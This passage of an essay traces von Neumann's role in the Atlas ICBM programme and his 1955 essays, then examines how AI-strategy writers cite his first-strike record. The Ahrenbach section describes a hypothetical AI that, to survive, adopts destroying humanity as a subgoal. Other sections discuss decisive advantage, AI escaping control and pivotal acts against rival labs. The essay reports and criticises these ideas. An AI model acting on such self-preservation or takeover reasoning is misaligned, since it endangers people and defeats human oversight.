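Gardner turned the advice into a plan to spend $1.5 billion over five years. The Air Force's top commanders endorsed it in March 1954, partly because they feared the Army would take over the missile if they refused. That month the United States tested a much lighter hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. The explosion was nearly three times as powerful as predicted and contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, but it confirmed that the kind of warhead von Neumann had forecast was feasible.

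On 14 May General Thomas White gave Atlas the Air Force's highest development priority. Schriever, now a brigadier general, opened the new management office that August in a disused church school near Los Angeles, where his officers wore civilian clothes to avoid attention.

The programme still had to compete with other military projects for money and materials. In February 1955 a panel of presidential advisers under James Killian, the president of MIT, urged the National Security Council to give the ICBM the highest national priority. Gardner, Schriever and von Neumann briefed Eisenhower at the White House in July, and on 13 September he issued a directive giving it that priority. The first Atlas missiles went on alert in California in September 1959, slightly sooner than the committee's most optimistic estimate. Bair notes that the original plan was for twenty or thirty ICBMs, but the American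 force was closer to a thousand at its peak.

Historians disagree about why the programme had not started sooner. Edmund Beard blamed Air Force officers who preferred bombers. He called the wait for a hydrogen warhead a "false issue", because fission bombs were already getting lighter in the late 1940s. The budgets seem to support him. Between 1951 and 1954 Atlas received $26.2 million, against $226 million for Snark and $248 million for Navaho. Bair also finds that the pressure for rapid development came from civilians such as Gardner and the committee.

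Gainor answers that Beard overlooked how much more powerful the hydrogen bomb was, which made the looser accuracy acceptable. Engineers also had no way to keep a warhead from burning up on reentering the atmosphere until 1952. That year Julian Allen, an aeronautical engineer, found that a blunt nose would push most of the heat away into the air. Gainor grants that the Air Staff resisted Atlas in 1951 and 1952, but says it did so partly because it did not expect a usable missile for another decade.

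Gainor explains the timing better than Beard does. The Air Force committed to Atlas about a year after hearing the warhead forecast, which is quick if it was as determined to block the missile as Beard suggests. Beard's argument still helps explain why Gardner needed an outside committee. Von Neumann's prestige probably saved some time, but Teller and RAND were giving the same advice, and the United States would very likely have built an ICBM without him.

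### On the Atomic Energy Commission

Von Neumann took his seat on the commission on 15 March 1955. Commissioners normally gave up their other consulting work, but after the Air Force and several senators objected, the government let him keep some military posts, including the chairmanship of the missile committee. He therefore advised on the missile while helping to run the agency that made its warhead.

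At the commission he worked on the supply of scarce materials for compact hydrogen bombs, and he argued against settling for the shorter-range missiles the Army wanted. He served as acting chairman for a time in the second half of 1955, while Lewis Strauss was away. That November he and three other commissioners said in a public statement on secrecy that the commission had been steadily declassifying non-military information about atomic energy (Strauss, Libby and colleagues, 1955, *Statement by Commissioners Strauss, Libby, von Neumann and Vance*).

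His doctors had found cancer that summer. He was soon in a wheelchair and spent most of his last year in hospital, though he remained a commissioner. He died before the first Atlas missile flew.

### The two essays of 1955

While on the commission, von Neumann published two essays on how the new weapons had changed war. In "Defense in Atomic War," a short paper for weapons specialists, he argued that in earlier wars a country surprised by a new weapon usually had time to devise a counter. Missiles with atomic warheads could decide a war within weeks, so a country would need its counters ready in advance. The paper recommends preparation and does not propose attacking first.

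In the other essay, *Can we survive technology?*, written for Fortune magazine, von Neumann (1955) argued that technology had outgrown the planet. For two centuries industrial countries had absorbed its shocks by expanding over more territory, but now "we are running out of room." He saw nuclear weapons as one case of this and expected control of the climate to become another.

The argument for preventive war in Blair's obituary started from almost the same premise but treated war with the Soviet Union as certain. In Fortune, von Neumann wrote that such tensions would normally have led to war, but that it would be "presumptuous" to say firmly whether they would by 1980.

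His recommendations were also different. He rejected a ban on dangerous technologies because their useful and harmful forms are too closely related to separate. He thought it would be better if nations gave up war as an instrument of policy, but he doubted they would still want to as memories of the Second World War faded. *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* reprints his view that the remaining safeguard was a series of "small, correct decisions". A preventive nuclear war would have been a single enormous decision that could not be corrected afterwards.

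In *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann gave the two superpowers "little chance of a purely passive equilibrium", so he had not come to believe that mutual fear alone would keep the peace. The Institute for Advanced Study, introducing its extract from the essay, nevertheless credits him with pioneering nuclear deterrence. The intercontinental missile he backed added to the instability he described, since it cut the warning of an attack from hours to about half an hour.

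Changed circumstances explain most of the difference, because by 1955 the Soviet Union could answer an attack with hydrogen bombs. Von Neumann was also a serving official, and could hardly have called for preventive war in a business magazine when Eisenhower's policy ruled it out.

His loss of certainty about war is harder to explain by the Soviet bombs. They made a war more terrible, but he could still have predicted one, and as late as 1951 he had told Strauss that he expected a "total" collision. He seems to have become less sure, perhaps because the years in which he had expected war had passed without it. Neither essay contains a moral objection to striking first, so there is no sign that he came to think an early attack would have been wrong.

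## How writers on AI use his record, 2014–2026

When writers on AI name von Neumann, they are usually thinking of the remark in *Life*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom cited him in 2014 as an advocate of using the nuclear monopoly, and contributors to the online forum LessWrong have since compared arguments about AI to his. One exception is the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, whose short portrait of him for *The Free Press* (Ellenberg 2025, *Americans to Celebrate*) starts from the *Fortune* essay and from von Neumann's fear that his own technologies might doom us.

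A larger group of writers makes similar arguments without relying on his record. The AI researcher Andrew Critch asks whether the first company with powerful AI should disable its competitors, and strategists ask whether the United States or China might attack the other's AI projects.

### Bostrom and the nuclear monopoly

Bostrom brings up von Neumann in *Superintelligence* (2014) when he asks what a project would do if its AI pulled far ahead of everyone else's. Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bostrom says a project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its lead is large enough for it to dominate the world completely. It could use that advantage to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. For Bostrom, that agency could be a dictator, a world democracy, or even a set of global norms strong enough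 to enforce themselves.

A short lead might be enough. In one of Bostrom's examples, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the AI does more to improve itself than everyone else does, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A rival six months behind reaches that point in month fifteen, three months after the leader has finished. The United States tested its first atomic bomb 49 months before the Soviet Union did, but it could not use the bomb to design better ones.

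Bostrom calls the American nuclear monopoly a "vaguely analogous" case. He writes that the United States could have built up its arsenal and then threatened a first strike on the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme, and carried out the threat if necessary. He names Russell and von Neumann as advocates of this "hardline approach", and treats the Baruch plan as a version of the gentler alternative.

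Bostrom's description of the hardline approach, "launching or threatening a first strike", conflates Russell's conditional threat with von Neumann's reported call for an attack. He is more careful in an endnote, where he presents the remark as a report, suggests that von Neumann may have made it to impress hawks in the McCarthy era, and says that nobody can know whether von Neumann would have launched an attack. Bostrom gives no evidence for the suggestion about hawks. It fits the date Blair gave, since Senator Joseph McCarthy began his campaign against supposed communists in February 1950, but it does not explain the earlier calls for an attack that Blair also reported.

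Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a retelling of Bostrom's chapter, omits these doubts and calls von Neumann a prominent advocate of the "malign" approach. It also describes Stalin counting the votes of his Warsaw Pact allies in 1946, although the pact was not formed until 1955.

Bostrom asks whether the things that restrain human organisations, such as dislike of risk, would restrain a superintelligent AI. Few people would bet all their savings on a coin toss for double or nothing, and no sensible government would accept a nine-in-ten chance of losing all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of growing tenfold. Neither bet changes the expected total (0.5 × 2 = 1, and 0.1 × 10 = 1), so an AI that valued every extra unit of resources equally would be indifferent to both, and would accept either at slightly better odds.

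Conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then shut out the remaining twenty-five. This gives everyone some reason to keep to the existing rules. An AI that acted as a single agent would not have this problem, though a large population of copies might.

Bostrom also thinks that conquering the world by nuclear war would have been "almost unthinkably" costly, even during the American nuclear monopoly. He asks the reader to imagine a country so advanced that it could disarm every other at the press of a button, without hurting anybody. Such a country would find a first strike much more tempting. This part of the argument holds even without an AI that has goals of its own, because a government with a large enough technical lead would face the same temptation.

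Bostrom says only that the United States "may have had" a decisive advantage or been in a position to get one. Its small stockpile of bombs probably did not give it such an advantage. American restraint therefore gives Bostrom weak evidence about what a country, or an AI, would do if it could win easily.

### A first-strike game between humans and an AI

In the LessWrong post "Destroy humanity as an immediate subgoal", Seth Ahrenbach attributes this kind of first-strike reasoning to the AI itself. His imagined AI has a filter on its actions that makes it unlikely to destroy humanity but cannot rule it out. The AI knows that people cannot be sure they are safe, and it predicts that their wish to survive will force them to destroy it. Each side can wait or destroy the other. According to Ahrenbach, this game has an equilibrium in which whoever moves first destroys the other. An AI that wants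 to survive would then adopt the destruction of humanity as a subgoal, although nobody gave it that goal. He concludes that people should not build such an AI now.

A commenter replied that replacing the AI with the Soviet Union and humanity with the United States basically gives you von Neumann's case for a first strike, and Ahrenbach agreed. The commenter pointed out that civilization had not ended in nuclear war, and asked what von Neumann's model had missed. Both thought it had missed retaliation, since attacking first no longer had an advantage once each side could strike back. The commenter also said that clever people who have learned some game theory make the mistake of finding one equilibrium, seeing that it is horrifying, and accepting it as "objectively correct" without asking whether the game has other equilibria or whether the players could change the game.

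An example with invented numbers shows why both questions matter. The human payoff comes first in each cell.

| | AI waits | AI strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans wait** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Humans strike** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. This game has two. If both wait, each gets 3 but would get only 2 by striking. If both strike, each gets 1 but would get 0 by waiting.

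Which of the two outcomes they reach depends on how much they fear each other. Suppose the humans think the AI will strike with probability *s*. Waiting is worth 3(1 − *s*) to them, and striking is worth 2(1 − *s*) + *s*, or 2 − *s*. Waiting is better as long as *s* is below one half. If the humans become frightened enough to put *s* above that, striking becomes the better choice, even though peace is stable in this game.

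If the payoff for striking a waiting rival is 4 instead of 2, the game becomes the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and striking is better no matter how peaceful the other side seems. Ahrenbach's argument needs something like this second game. He admitted that his case would be stronger if he could prove that his equilibrium was the only one.

Ahrenbach replied to the commenter that the United States and the Soviet Union could each keep some weapons safe from a first strike, but a superintelligent AI would probably gain a decisive advantage if it tried to, unless people had already built in some means of retaliation. That seems right, and it is the hardest point in the comparison to answer, because people would need a threat that a much more intelligent opponent could neither find nor disable. Ahrenbach added that a proof of the AI's good behaviour would remove the game, since people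 would no longer have a reason to attack it.

His history is shakier. The post turns a secondhand remark into a recommendation to launch a nuclear strike on Moscow.

### Should the first project stop the others?

People can also apply first-strike reasoning to other people's AI projects. A pivotal act is a single action, usually by the first project with powerful AI, that stops others from building dangerous AI. Critch, who does not mention von Neumann, published a critique of the idea in 2022. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted AI companies to do this by force. He set out their argument in three steps, using AGI for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of task:

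1. AGI could cause human extinction if its makers do not align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group builds it safely but lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch more or less accepts the first two steps but denies that the third follows, because a company close to AGI would have other surprising capabilities to show influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. The argument Blair reported has a similar unsupported step, the assumption that war with the Soviet Union was certain.

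Critch also thinks the plan does harm before anyone acts on it. Competitors who learn of it will fear for their property and physical safety, and will race harder. The company's staff may stop trusting one another. If the company gets a powerful AI, it will be under pressure to use it quickly, before a rival can prevent that. Critch would like humanity to have some way of destroying hardware in an emergency, for instance with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but he does not want AI companies to plan it.

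Some readers answered that people favour pivotal acts because they have already given up on governments. One of them wrote, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The two sides disagree mainly about whether to rely on governments, and events since 2022 have slightly strengthened Critch's case. According to CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. That is still far from a rule that would stop a dangerous project.

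In another LessWrong exchange, which does name von Neumann, participants discussed whether a small coalition with a permanent monopoly on superintelligence would repeat his proposal. One thought it would look much more like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. This commenter argued that in von Neumann's time nobody could have stopped the Soviet bomb by force without using nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China could control the supply of AI chips, monitor data centres and restrict only capabilities related to weapons. Other countries would then still get most of the benefits.

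This is a fair distinction, but inspection has a mixed record. India, Pakistan and North Korea all built bombs despite international efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The coalition would still have to decide what to do about a country that refused. *The Perpetual Technological Cage* predicts that the United States and China would stop others "with force if necessary". It also warns that a monopoly on superintelligence, unlike nuclear controls, would restrict "the means of invention itself".

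*Please Don't Win the AI Race* openly accepts the threat of force. It proposes a moratorium that would begin as a treaty between the United States and China and grow into a global accord, with nuclear reprisals against violators as a last resort. Russell is a closer precedent than von Neumann, since he too wanted international control backed by a threat of war.

### Attacks between states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to attack one another's AI projects and hope this expectation can be a basis for stability. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a system in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance meets "preventive sabotage by rivals". The sabotage could range from a secret cyberattack to the bombing of a data centre. The paper mentions Russell rather than von Neumann when it discusses the nuclear monopoly.

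Von Neumann reportedly wanted the country that was ahead to strike the one behind, whereas under MAIM the countries behind sabotage the leader. A closer nuclear parallel to MAIM would be Soviet agents wrecking equipment at Los Alamos in 1944.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, explains the hope behind the scheme, which is that if states can detect and deter one another's attempts to build superintelligence, the world might be able to delay it until people are ready for it. But a government that thinks it can hide its project has less reason to be deterred.

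In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to rivals. The newsletter Import AI discussed a later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and summed up the answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. This means that people who advise governments may make a preventive attack more likely if they convince leaders that AI will transform the balance of power, but will leave leaders unprepared if they keep quiet. In the 1940s, opponents of preventive war had a similar worry about telling the public that war was inevitable.

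In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the danger of war is a reason not to race to superintelligence at all. They start from two beliefs that might lead the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state to build it, and the second is that governments are rational and understand this. But if China's government also believes in that advantage, it has a strong reason to attack before the United States finishes. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a race would raise the risk of losing control of the AI, and that victory could concentrate enough power to undermine democracy in the winning country.

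The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that governments probably would not hold back even if they accepted this. A government that sees defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe will race anyway, because racing gives it some chance of winning. Von Neumann's reported argument followed much the same logic. If the later disaster is certain and terrible enough, almost any risk taken now looks acceptable.

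CNAS instead questions whether AGI would give a state a decisive advantage. The state would still have to turn AGI into wealth, weapons and influence at a reasonable cost, and it might sometimes fail. If so, states have less reason to race or to attack.

CNAS nevertheless wants the United States to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The report's author, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, thinks the government should consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China is about to get there first. That would be preventive war in the full sense. Iran has already bombed data centres, hitting Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But China has nuclear weapons, so an American attack on it would risk nuclear retaliation, which an attack on the Soviet Union in 1947 would not have done. William Hartung, an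 arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres over what they might be used for in future.

Other strategists want to reduce the incentive to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises MAIM for relying on threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. AGI Rideout, a strategy published by RAND, would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it. If a country could survive coming second, its government would have less reason to strike first. The strategy is much less reassuring if Bostrom is right that one project could get so far ahead that no defence would work.

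### How well the analogy fits

The analogy is strongest on the fear of losing permanently. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead could grow quickly once AI takes over AI research. The leader could then interfere with its rivals' projects and build an economic and eventually military advantage that they could not reverse. Someone who believes this will think the time to act is running out, as von Neumann thought it was for the United States.

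During the nuclear monopoly, however, the leader was under pressure to strike early, before its rival caught up. If a lead in AI tends to grow, the leader benefits from waiting, and the pressure to strike early is on whoever is behind. A leader might still want to act if it feared that a rival would build unsafe AI, which is the reasoning behind pivotal acts.

Another difference is that a government could sabotage a rival without killing anyone, by corrupting a training run or cutting the power to a data centre. This first step would do far less harm than an atomic attack, so *C* is smaller in the inequality given earlier. But *q*, the chance of preventing the later disaster, is probably smaller too, because the rival can repair the damage and try again. The attacker would have to repeat the sabotage, and each attempt would carry some risk of war.

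It would also be harder to know when to act. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet test within days, which showed that the American monopoly was over. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither discrete nor observable. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the ambiguous period before AGI might be more dangerous than the race itself. The most capable models now need large data centres, which are difficult to hide. This gives inspectors an advantage that Bostrom did not expect in 2014, when he wrote that AI research "requires only a personal computer". But a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show how capable the model inside it is.

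The biggest difference from the atomic bomb is that a superintelligent AI might disobey the people who built it and take over their country. IAPS points out that an American superintelligence could escape control and disempower both the United States and China, which for China would be no better than American domination. China would therefore have a reason to stop an unsafe American project even if it trusted the American government completely. The American government would have the same reason to stop it, so the two countries share an interest in restraint that the United States and the Soviet Union lacked when they argued over the Baruch plan.
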